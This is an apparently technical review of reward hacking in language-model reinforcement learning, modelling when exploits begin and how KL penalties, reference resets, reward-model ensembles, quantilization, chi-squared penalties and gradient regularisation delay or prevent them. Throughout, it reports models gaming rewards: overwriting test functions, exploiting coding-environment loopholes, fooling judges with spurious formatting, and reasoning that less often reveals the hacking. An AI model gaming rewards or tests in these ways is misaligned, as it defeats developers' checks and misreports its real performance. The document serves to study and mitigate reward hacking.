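An exploit that takes a long time to appear may still spread quickly once it does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes a shortcut's discoverability (how soon hacking begins) from its exploitability (how fast the hacking then grows). Here "discoverability" covers everything up to onset, including early amplification. The researchers tried four shortcuts on two tasks in CHERRL, and six of the eight combinations led to hacking.

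One hypothesis is that hacking begins sooner when a shortcut tends to occur in good responses, because rewards for good work then reinforce the shortcut too. The measure of this tendency is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, calculated over the first 60 steps.

| Task and shortcut | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
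| Health questions, friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions, favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions, three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Shortcuts with lower ratios generally took hold later, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because there are only six runs and the ratio doesn't measure how common each shortcut was. Self-praise could have taken hold late just because it was rare at the start. The CHERRL researchers suspect that rarity explains why two combinations never led to hacking.

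They also repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5, and report that the pattern held at every bonus size. Their published figures don't support this for the two shortcuts they compared. At both new sizes, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words in health answers but took hold at least 180 steps later.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the favoured words, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format. This is a fairly modest effect for a bonus more than three times as large, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. If the responses in a group would otherwise earn the same reward, this division cancels the size of the bonus completely, so the size matters only relative to other differences in reward.

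After onset, every shortcut except the three-part format spread quickly. The format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. The researchers think it spread slowly because it was hard for the model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each shortcut, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. With only one slow shortcut, they can't rule out other causes.

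How fast an exploit grows once it appears determines how long a developer has to react. Self-praise took hold more than 150 steps later than the format, but once it appeared, developers had much less time to stop the run before it dominated the responses.

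## What a KL penalty delays and what it prevents

A KL penalty has almost no effect on discovery, because it is zero when training starts. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, gives the estimate that many versions of GRPO use. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a response, it is

$$\rho - \ln\rho - 1,$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy. At the first step $\rho$ is 1, so the estimate is zero, and it grows as the two probabilities separate. Take the earlier example in which the reference policy exploits 1% of the time and the trained policy half the time, and treat each response as one token. The estimate is 2.93 for the exploit and 0.30 for the honest attempt, and their average is the divergence of 1.61 calculated before.

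Until an exploit earns a reward, the penalty mostly keeps the exploit's probability near its starting value. This may help or hurt, since without the penalty, training on other rewards could have made the exploit more or less common. The penalty matters mainly during amplification, when training reinforces an exploit that has already earned a reward.

### How far exploits can spread

If training continues until the penalised objective stops improving, the final policy has a simple form. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. This means that

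$$r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

must be the same for every response $y$ to a prompt. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each response's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

Now suppose there are only two responses, an exploit and an honest attempt that fails. The exploit has a starting probability of $p_0$ and earns $D$ more than the honest attempt. Its final probability $p^*$ satisfies

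$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{D}{\beta} - L, \qquad L = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

Exploits stay below half of responses only if the right-hand side is negative, which requires $\beta > D/L$. For $p_0 = 0.00001$ and $D = 1$, $L$ is about 11.5 and the threshold is about 0.087. Exploits are still common just above the threshold, making up 18% of responses at $\beta = 0.1$, but they fall to 0.15% at $\beta = 0.2$.

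The threshold changes slowly with the exploit's starting probability. It is 0.22 for an exploit that starts at 1% of responses and 0.072 for one that starts at one in a million, so an exploit 10,000 times rarer needs a penalty about a third as strong. The threshold is more sensitive to the reward, and doubles when $D$ doubles.

In GRPO, $D$ is the difference in reward divided by the standard deviation, because the objective Lian gives adds the penalty after that division. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a gap of 1 becomes at least 2. A gap of 2 raises the threshold for the exploit that starts at one in 100,000 from 0.087 to about 0.17.

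In the Qwen3-4B runs, attempts to hack began at 0.09% of answers, so $L$ was about 7.0, and a gap of 2 gives a threshold of about 0.29. Deng and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 0.001, nearly 300 times lower. On this calculation, it is unsurprising that hacking took over despite the penalty.

### How long the delay lasts

Below the threshold the penalty can only delay onset, if onset means that half of rollouts are exploits. An idealised model gives a formula for the delay. It assumes natural-gradient updates, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. Let $w$ be the rise in the exploit's log-odds since training began. Then

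$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,(D - \beta w),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $\beta w$ is the pull of the penalty. It is zero at first and strengthens as the exploit becomes more common.

Onset comes when $w = L$. Without the penalty this takes $L/(\eta D)$ steps. With it, the time is

$$t = -\frac{1}{\eta\beta}\ln\left(1 - \frac{\beta L}{D}\right),$$

so the penalty multiplies the time to onset by

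$$\frac{-\ln(1-u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\beta L}{D}.$$

For the exploit that starts at one in 100,000, with $D = 1$, the penalty multiplies the time to onset by about 1.14 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 2.8 at $\beta = 0.08$. A run that would have reached onset at step 100 without the penalty would reach it at step 114 or step 276, respectively. The factor grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches the threshold.

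This model is an illustration, not a forecast for real runs. It has one prompt and two responses with fixed rewards, its updates have no sampling noise, and the policy learns nothing else. It also leaves out the time a policy takes to discover the exploit, since the exploit's probability starts rising at once.

The choice of update rule matters a great deal. Natural-gradient updates without a penalty make a rare exploit double at regular intervals. Under the earlier rule of a fixed gain per reward, most of the wait passes while the exploit is still rare and the penalty is weak. Reducing the effect of each reward by the penalty gives a delay factor of about

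$$\int_0^L \frac{e^{-w}}{1-\beta w/D}\,dw.$$

The table compares the two rules for the same exploit.

| β | Final share of exploits | Delay factor with regular doubling | Delay factor with a fixed gain per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Nearly 100% | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 99.98% | 1.49 | 1.06 |
| 0.08 | 73% | 2.76 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 18% | No onset | No onset |
| 0.20 | 0.15% | No onset | No onset |

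With a fixed gain per reward, even a penalty just below the threshold increases the time to exploit by only about a tenth. The experiments on how exploits spread gave some support to each rule, so the same $\beta$ might nearly triple the time to exploit in one setup and barely change it in another.

Whether the penalty delays hacking or prevents it also depends on the definition of onset. If onset means exploits in 5% of rollouts instead of half, a run at $\beta = 0.1$ reaches it, because the exploit rate eventually levels off at 18%. With regular doubling, the penalty then delays onset by a factor of 2.3.

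The penalty holds back a rare honest skill as much as an equally rare exploit, but it holds back responses that were already common less. At $\beta = 0.08$ with regular doubling, an honest solution that starts at 20% of responses takes 6% longer to reach half than it would without the penalty, while the rare exploit takes 2.8 times as long. A penalty is therefore most useful when the developer wants to strengthen skills the model already shows fairly often and the exploits are much rarer.

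### When honest answers earn the same reward

So far we have compared the exploit with a failed attempt. If an honest solution earns the same reward as the exploit, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. The optimal policy then has the same ratio of exploits to honest solutions as the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and exploits the loophole 0.1% of the time. The optimal policy keeps this ratio of 200 solutions to one exploit, so even if the penalty is so weak that nearly every response earns the reward, only 0.5% of responses are exploits. On a harder problem that the reference policy solves 0.01% of the time and still exploits 0.1% of the time, exploits would make up 91% of rewarded responses.

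A slightly higher reward for the exploit can remove this protection. A bonus of 0.5 multiplies the ratio of exploits to solutions by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 148, which leaves honest solutions barely ahead on the easier problem. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 22,000, and exploits outnumber solutions by about 110 to one.

Real training can change the ratio even when the rewards are equal, because an update for one problem also affects the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and some wrong answers that they had chosen. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while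 keeping the number of accepted wrong answers per problem fixed.

Before reinforcement learning, a wrong answer accounted for about 13% of the probability of a rewarded response. With no penalty and each wrong answer accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. The model sometimes gave the same wrong answer on other problems, where the verifier rejected it, and those rejections made it less likely everywhere. When the verifier accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, that answer was never rejected. The share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs varied widely and the median was 11%. At a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

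A KL penalty interfered with the useful correction. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned the share to its starting value, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821 over ten seeds. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

The retained wrong answers explain most of the lost accuracy. If they make up 13% of rewarded responses, accuracy can't exceed about 87% even when every response earns a reward. The remaining five percentage points probably come from slower or limited learning. At $\beta = 0.3$ the optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by only 28, so a correct answer that starts with a probability of 1% ends at about 22%.

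An exploit such as overwriting the test function works on every problem, so it resembles a case where training has no rejections to learn from. The reference policy's low rate of hacking may then be worth preserving. But Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in a tiny model, and nobody has measured how these effects balance in a large language model.

### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that the penalty doesn't hold back learning for the rest of the run. In the two-response model, this removes the protection. At $\beta = 0.1$, exploits settle at 18% of responses. If that policy becomes the new reference, $L$ falls from 11.5 to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 0.66. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, exploits then rise to 99.98% of responses.

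*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that resetting the reference policy between $k$ periods of training, each run to the optimum, gives the same final policy as a penalty of $\beta/k$ without resets. Even with $\beta = 1$, more than ten times the original threshold, exploits would pass half by the twelfth period.

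In their experiments, resets nevertheless often helped. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards from a learned reward model, and used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. They reset the reference policy every 200 steps and tuned $\beta$ separately with and without resets for the Pythia models. The table gives the share of summaries that the larger reward model scored above a reference summary.

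| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The formula predicted the proxy reward fairly well. With Pythia 1B, training with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ and training with a fixed reference policy at $\beta = 0.06$ reached similar proxy rewards by step 1,200. The true reward, which the formula doesn't describe, was much higher with resets.

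Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the long stretch of training between resets. After the proxy reward had levelled off, the updates kept moving the policy towards responses that the reward model scored more accurately, an effect they relate to gradient regularisation. The next reset held the policy near those responses. Weakening the penalty on a matching schedule while keeping the original reference policy worked better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as the resets.

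On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, resets beat an ordinary penalty only with the smallest model, scoring 17.4% against 16.9%. They scored lower with the middle model (27.1% against 27.6%) and the largest (49.2% against 52.8%). All of these tests used learned reward models, whose accuracy can vary as the policy changes. If a loophole always gives full reward, the policy has no region of more accurate reward to move towards, so the takeover in the two-response model remains a realistic concern when a test suite has planted or overlooked flaws.

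### Quality as the policy moves away

The earliest careful measurements of the penalty's effect looked at overall quality, not individual exploits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements, then optimised policies against the proxies. True reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

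They measured the distance as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, with the initial policy as the reference. For reinforcement learning, the change in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, it followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd).$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ depend on factors such as the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

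The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If true reward peaked at step 1,000, the whole gain would be gone by about step 2,700. Best-of-$n$ sampling loses its gain at twice its peak distance.

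In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy but didn't change the true reward at that distance. The penalty also made the true reward level off earlier, an effect they compared to early stopping. They cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

If this holds, time to exploit measured in steps overstates the penalty's benefit, because the policy reaches the same quality at the same distance, just later. But a penalty that makes the policy settle before the peak is still useful if there is no way to recognise the peak and stop there. Policies trained with resets reached a higher true reward than any constant penalty did at comparable distances, which suggests that distance isn't all that matters.

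If the penalty is too weak, the peak and the collapse can happen in the same run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B on the Reddit task for 2,000 steps, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With $\beta = 0.01$, the share of preferred summaries peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0%, not far above the 15.7% before reinforcement learning. The true reward was highest at a KL divergence of about 100, where the penalty was only about one unit of reward.

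They also swept $\beta$ with their own method, SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to responses whose scores a small change in the reward model could reverse. It ended at 60.0% at $\beta = 0.01$, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the true reward collapsed under both methods, so SignCert-PO didn't replace the penalty. Stronger penalties kept the ordinary policy closer to the reference but also prevented some possible improvement.

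The comparison may understate how well the ordinary penalty works. Ono and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing between them. Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 0.08, and their best run with a fixed reference policy reached 62.2% on the same task, with the same size of model and the same stand-in for true quality. They also trained the reward model on more than twice as many preference pairs and used a higher learning rate, so $\beta$ may not explain the difference. Still, a collapse at $\beta = 0.01$ is weak evidence about what a penalty five times stronger would do.

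Lian trained models on an arithmetic game and found that accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall as the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ increased. A developer therefore can't safely infer how one penalty will affect performance from the results of a weaker and a stronger one.

### When no fixed penalty is enough

The threshold $D/L$ exists because the exploit's reward is limited. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme overestimates are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. They proved that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired, while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

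For example, suppose a response erroneously receives a reward of $t$, and the reference policy produces it with probability $1/t^2$. If a new policy produces it with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before, its expected reward rises by about 10.

| Reward $t$ | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | One in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

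The gain stays the same while the penalty falls almost to zero. In terms of the threshold, $D$ grows in proportion to $t$ but $L$ grows only as $\log t$, so no fixed $\beta$ is strong enough for every such response. With a light tail, where the starting probability falls as $e^{-t}$, the same gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10.

This kind of hacking policy would also be hard to recognise from its exploit rate. In the second row, only one response in 100,000 is an exploit, far below any onset threshold in use, yet exploits account for nearly all the gain in reward.

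The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalised run is more likely to move far from the reference policy while its reward rises. They also proved that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Independence probably fails in practice, since many errors are tied to features of good answers, such as length or confidence.

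They tested two reward models, whose rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored unusually highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13, so it is a very poor exploit under a KL penalty. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem. Most verifiable rewards are bounded, including the one in the Qwen coding environment, which is at most 3.5 points, so what matters there is whether $\beta$ exceeds the threshold.

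The reference policy can also weaken the protection. Developers often want the model to avoid anything a trusted person would never do. If the reference policy behaved exactly like that person, an exploit would have a probability of zero and any positive $\beta$ would rule it out. But the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it gives some probability to responses that none of them would write. If $p_0$ is 0.00001 instead of zero, the threshold of 0.087 applies.

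*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies this gap for an ideal imitator that weighs many hypotheses about the trusted person it copies. A penalty based on such an imitator amounts to "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and in unfamiliar situations the imitator may not know what the person would never do. The paper proposes using a pessimistic imitator instead, which Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022. With high probability, this imitator gives each action no more probability than the person would, and it uses the remaining probability to ask for help. When that bound holds, a KL penalty towards the pessimistic imitator is at least as strong as one towards the person.

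The drawback is that the system may need human help indefinitely. In some situations, there may be no policy close to such a cautious reference. The guarantee is also theoretical and doesn't cover the ordinary language models that developers use as reference policies.

### Runs with and without the penalty

The most direct evidence on timing comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open-weight models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters on programming problems. The environment had three known loopholes, which the prompt described and prohibited.

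Golechha and colleagues trained each of the four models with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack with most of these values. In further runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they varied $\beta$ up to 0.1, and hacking developed faster when the penalty was weaker. This is what we would expect if the penalty delays hacking, although they didn't estimate the delay across repeated runs.

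The two-response model would predict only a small delay in this range. If exploits began at 0.1% of attempts and the rescaled reward gap was 2, the threshold would be about 0.29. With regular doubling, onset would come about 4% later at $\beta = 0.02$ and 23% later at $\beta = 0.1$. Delays of that size are hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. The prompt described the loopholes, so the true starting rate may have been higher and the predicted delay even smaller.

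A modest penalty can work much better against a different kind of exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with another small model as the judge. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, its accuracy rose to 55.5%.

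They also trained the same models with a program checking the answers, which removed that way of fooling the judge. The penalty had helped the larger policy a great deal when the reward had this serious flaw, but now it made almost no difference, with the policy scoring 72.4% with it and 72.9% without. It lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

The mathematics runs can't show whether the penalty prevented the larger policy from fooling the judge or only delayed it past the end of training. The policy could already solve more than a third of the problems, so it could also earn reward by answering honestly. The AISI runs excluded easy programming problems, which left fewer opportunities to earn reward without an exploit. This difference may explain part of the contrast, along with the stronger penalty and the hints in the prompt.

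In a follow-up, UK AISI found that a model's written reasoning matched its hacking less often under a KL penalty. The comparison covered three seeds of Olmo-3-32b and one of Qwen-2.5-32b, with $\beta = 0.02$. A detector that relies on the written reasoning could therefore detect hacking later in penalised runs, even if it began at the same step as in unpenalised runs.

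## How conservative objectives change the time to exploit

A KL penalty applies to every movement away from the reference policy, whether or not the reward is reliable there. Conservative objectives target the outputs with the least trustworthy rewards. They lower the estimated reward of those outputs, cap their probability, penalize rare outputs more heavily than a KL penalty does, or downweight updates based on doubtful rewards. Some of these methods limit exploits however long training continues, while others only slow their growth.

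### Lowering the reward of an exploit

The simplest conservative objective takes the lowest score from several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this rule, known as worst-case optimisation, with uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

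Suppose four of five reward models correctly give an exploit 0, but the fifth gives it 1. The average is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance term lowers this to 0.12, and the worst-case score is 0. The variance grows with the square of the mistake, so larger mistakes are penalised more heavily. If the fifth model gives the exploit 5, the average is 1 but the penalised score is −1.

An exploit can still spread if its score is small but positive. In the two-response model of the KL penalty, with regular doubling and $\beta = 0$, cutting the exploit's advantage from 1 to 0.12 delays onset by a factor of about eight but doesn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty can prevent it. For an exploit that starts at one in 100,000 responses, the same cut lowers the $\beta$ needed to keep it below half of responses from 0.087 to about 0.01. GRPO can undo this benefit because it divides by the standard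 deviation, which can cancel the difference between a score of 0.12 and a score of 1.

Coste and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps, with five small reward models as the proxy and a 7-billion-parameter one as the true reward. Without a KL penalty, both conservative objectives reduced the late fall in true reward but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ prevented the fall without notably lowering performance. With a single reward model, preventing the fall took $\beta = 0.2$, which substantially lowered performance.

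These results can't be used to determine how long conservative objectives delay exploitation, because Coste and colleagues plotted true reward against KL divergence instead of training steps and otherwise compared final scores. They also doubled the number of steps for their largest reward models, because the policy learned more slowly from them. Even a delay measured in steps would have reflected both resistance to hacking and slow learning.

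Both rules work only if at least one reward model does not overrate the exploit. Suppose each of five models overrates a fifth of possible exploits. All five will overrate the same exploit about 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if their errors are identical.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble share mistakes. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run, and ensembles of them worked better. In one summarisation test, summaries selected by an ensemble from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with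 87.3% for an ensemble from the same run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate hacking. About 8% of the responses in the assistant training data contained lists, and raters didn't prefer them to other responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of responses contained lists, about the same as with three of the five members used alone. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these changes against training steps but didn't report when they began, so their numbers don't show whether the ensemble delayed them.

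*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this failure. When the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, training moves the policy toward the one that maximizes the biased average reward, and longer training only moves it closer. Good ensembles of unbiased reward models come with a guarantee, but a developer can't tell whether the models are unbiased from their agreement alone.

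If the cautious score never exceeded the true reward, any policy whose cautious score was above the starting policy's true reward would be a real improvement, however long it had trained. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) aims to keep the cautious score from exceeding the true reward by lowering the score of responses that are unusual for the model. But this would have to work even for outputs that training hasn't produced yet. The paper's experiments only select the best of several responses from a fixed model, so they don't measure how long training takes to find an exploit.

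A later test of uncertainty-weighted optimisation was less favourable. Ono and colleagues used an ensemble of three smaller reward models, to keep the total size comparable with a single one. On the Reddit summarisation task, the ensemble did worse than their ordinary version of GRPO with all four policy models. With Pythia 1B, the final share of preferred summaries was 6.1%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. Larger reward models didn't improve that result, so the small size of the original ones probably doesn't explain it. On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble did better than ordinary training with both models tested.

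Ensembles also take more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. In tests by Ono and colleagues, the final score with AdvPO was 47.0% for Pythia 1B, but for Qwen 2.5 1.5B it was 58.1%, below the 66.9% from ordinary training.

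### Capping the probability of an exploit

Quantilization limits how often a system can choose any action, whatever its estimated reward. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method, which ranks actions from a trusted distribution by estimated utility and picks at random from the top share $q$.

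A top-10% quantilizer keeps a tenth of the original probability and scales it up to 100%. Each surviving action becomes ten times as likely, and the rest become impossible. In general,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}.$$

A top-10% quantilizer has an expected cost at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, for any cost that is never negative. Qwen3-4B attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training, so a quantilizer based on it would do so in at most 0.9%. An exploit would have to appear in at least 5% of the original model's answers to appear in half of the quantilizer's.

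If onset is defined as exploits appearing in half of rollouts, the cap prevents onset for every rarer exploit. However, the first sampled exploit may come sooner, because exploits tend to score well and so usually fall in the top tenth. At 256 rollouts per step, attempts would rise from about one every four steps to more than two per step.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a condition for the bound on a quantilizer's loss. It divides true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and the trusted distribution loses $k$ on average from this part, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ on average. An average loss of 0.2 could become 2 for a top-10% quantilizer ($q = 0.1$).

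If the hidden part can also be positive, large gains can offset large losses in the average. Suppose 1% of trusted actions have a hidden loss of 100 and another 1% have a hidden gain of 100, so the average is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful actions at the top and the beneficial ones at the bottom, the quantilizer chooses the harmful ones 10% of the time and loses 10 on average. Carey proved that when the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution keeps a guarantee.

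Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They achieved higher true reward than reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, they did somewhat worse in two tasks and clearly better only in the third, with a top-1% quantilizer. Carey reports final performance, which can't show whether exploitation was delayed.

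The cap also weakens with repetition. If a developer trains a model to imitate the top tenth of its responses, then repeats the process with the new model as the trusted distribution, the combined cap is 100 times the original probability. After five rounds, an exploit that began at one in 100,000 could appear in every response. Choosing each word separately from the top tenth has the same effect, because five choices in one response also allow a factor of 100,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

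### Making rare outputs costlier

A chi-squared penalty builds a similar cap into the training objective. It replaces the KL divergence with

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Huang and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in 2024 for training directly on preference data, and Laidlaw and colleagues proposed one for reinforcement learning. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, the factor grows only in a straight line. If the best and worst rewards differ by $D$, it can't exceed

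$$1 + \frac{D}{2\beta}.$$

With $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, no response can become more than six times as common as before. The table applies this limit to a group of responses that earn 1 while all others earn 0.

| Starting share | Final share with KL, β = 0.1 | Final share with chi-squared, β = 0.1 | Share with a top-10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 18% | 0.006% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.6% | 1% |
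| 1% | 99.5% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |

The rows apply equally to exploits and honest skills. A chi-squared penalty lets a model perfect a behavior it already shows 20% of the time, while holding a rare exploit near its starting rate. It also prevents the model from mastering an honest skill it shows only 1% of the time.

This penalty also handles the heavy-tailed errors that can defeat any fixed KL penalty. For any error in the reward, the average error can rise by at most

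$$\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. In the earlier example, a policy gained 10 units of false reward while its KL divergence fell almost to zero. Its chi-squared divergence is about 100 however extreme the error is, so the gain isn't worth the penalty if $\beta$ is above 0.1.

These limits describe the optimum of the penalised objective, so they don't depend on the number of training steps. But training has to estimate the divergence from samples, and the probability ratios become enormous in long responses. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. A penalty strong enough to stop a rare exploit could therefore also stop a harmless change of style. Developers can apply the penalty to each token instead, but the per-token caps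 then multiply across the response, as they do for a quantilizer.

### Avoiding unreliable updates

Gradient regularisation leaves the reward alone and changes how training climbs it. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models are often wrong where the reward rises to a sharp peak, because true quality shouldn't change abruptly between similar responses. Their method penalises the squared size of the gradient (the direction and steepness of the update):

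$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. This steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate the extra term, they take a small trial step along the gradient and measure how much the gradient changes. In one setup, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was minor because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

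They proved a link between flatness and accuracy for simplified policies with continuous actions. Their theory sets no limit on exploits, and they warn that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. A loophole that always earns full reward creates such a region. In the two-response model, with the exploit's log-odds as the only parameter, the gradient is $Dp(1-p)$, which is close to zero when exploits are rare or nearly universal. The penalty therefore barely slows an exploit while it is rare, slows it most at about 21% of responses, and speeds it up after it passes half.

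Exploits that depend on confusing a judge may be less stable, and the method worked well against them. With a small language model judging school mathematics answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 67.8% accuracy, compared with 55.5% under a KL penalty. The smaller policy reached 41.0%, compared with 24.2%, averaged over three seeds. The regularised runs didn't collapse as the unregularised runs did, so they give only a lower limit on the delay. In the unregularised runs, the gradient grew as hacking began, which might serve as a warning sign.

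The paper's other experiments provide less evidence about timing. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation raised the largest model's win rate to 59.2%, from 52.8% with a KL penalty. However, Ackermann and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its win rate during training, so the final score can hide a later collapse. On harder mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, they reported accuracy every 250 steps. For the hardest fifth of problems, accuracy without regularisation peaked at 15.2% at step 250 and fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularisation, it was 16.2% at step 1,000, so a decline began later or not at all. But the differences are small, and the decline involved neglecting hard problems rather than using a loophole.

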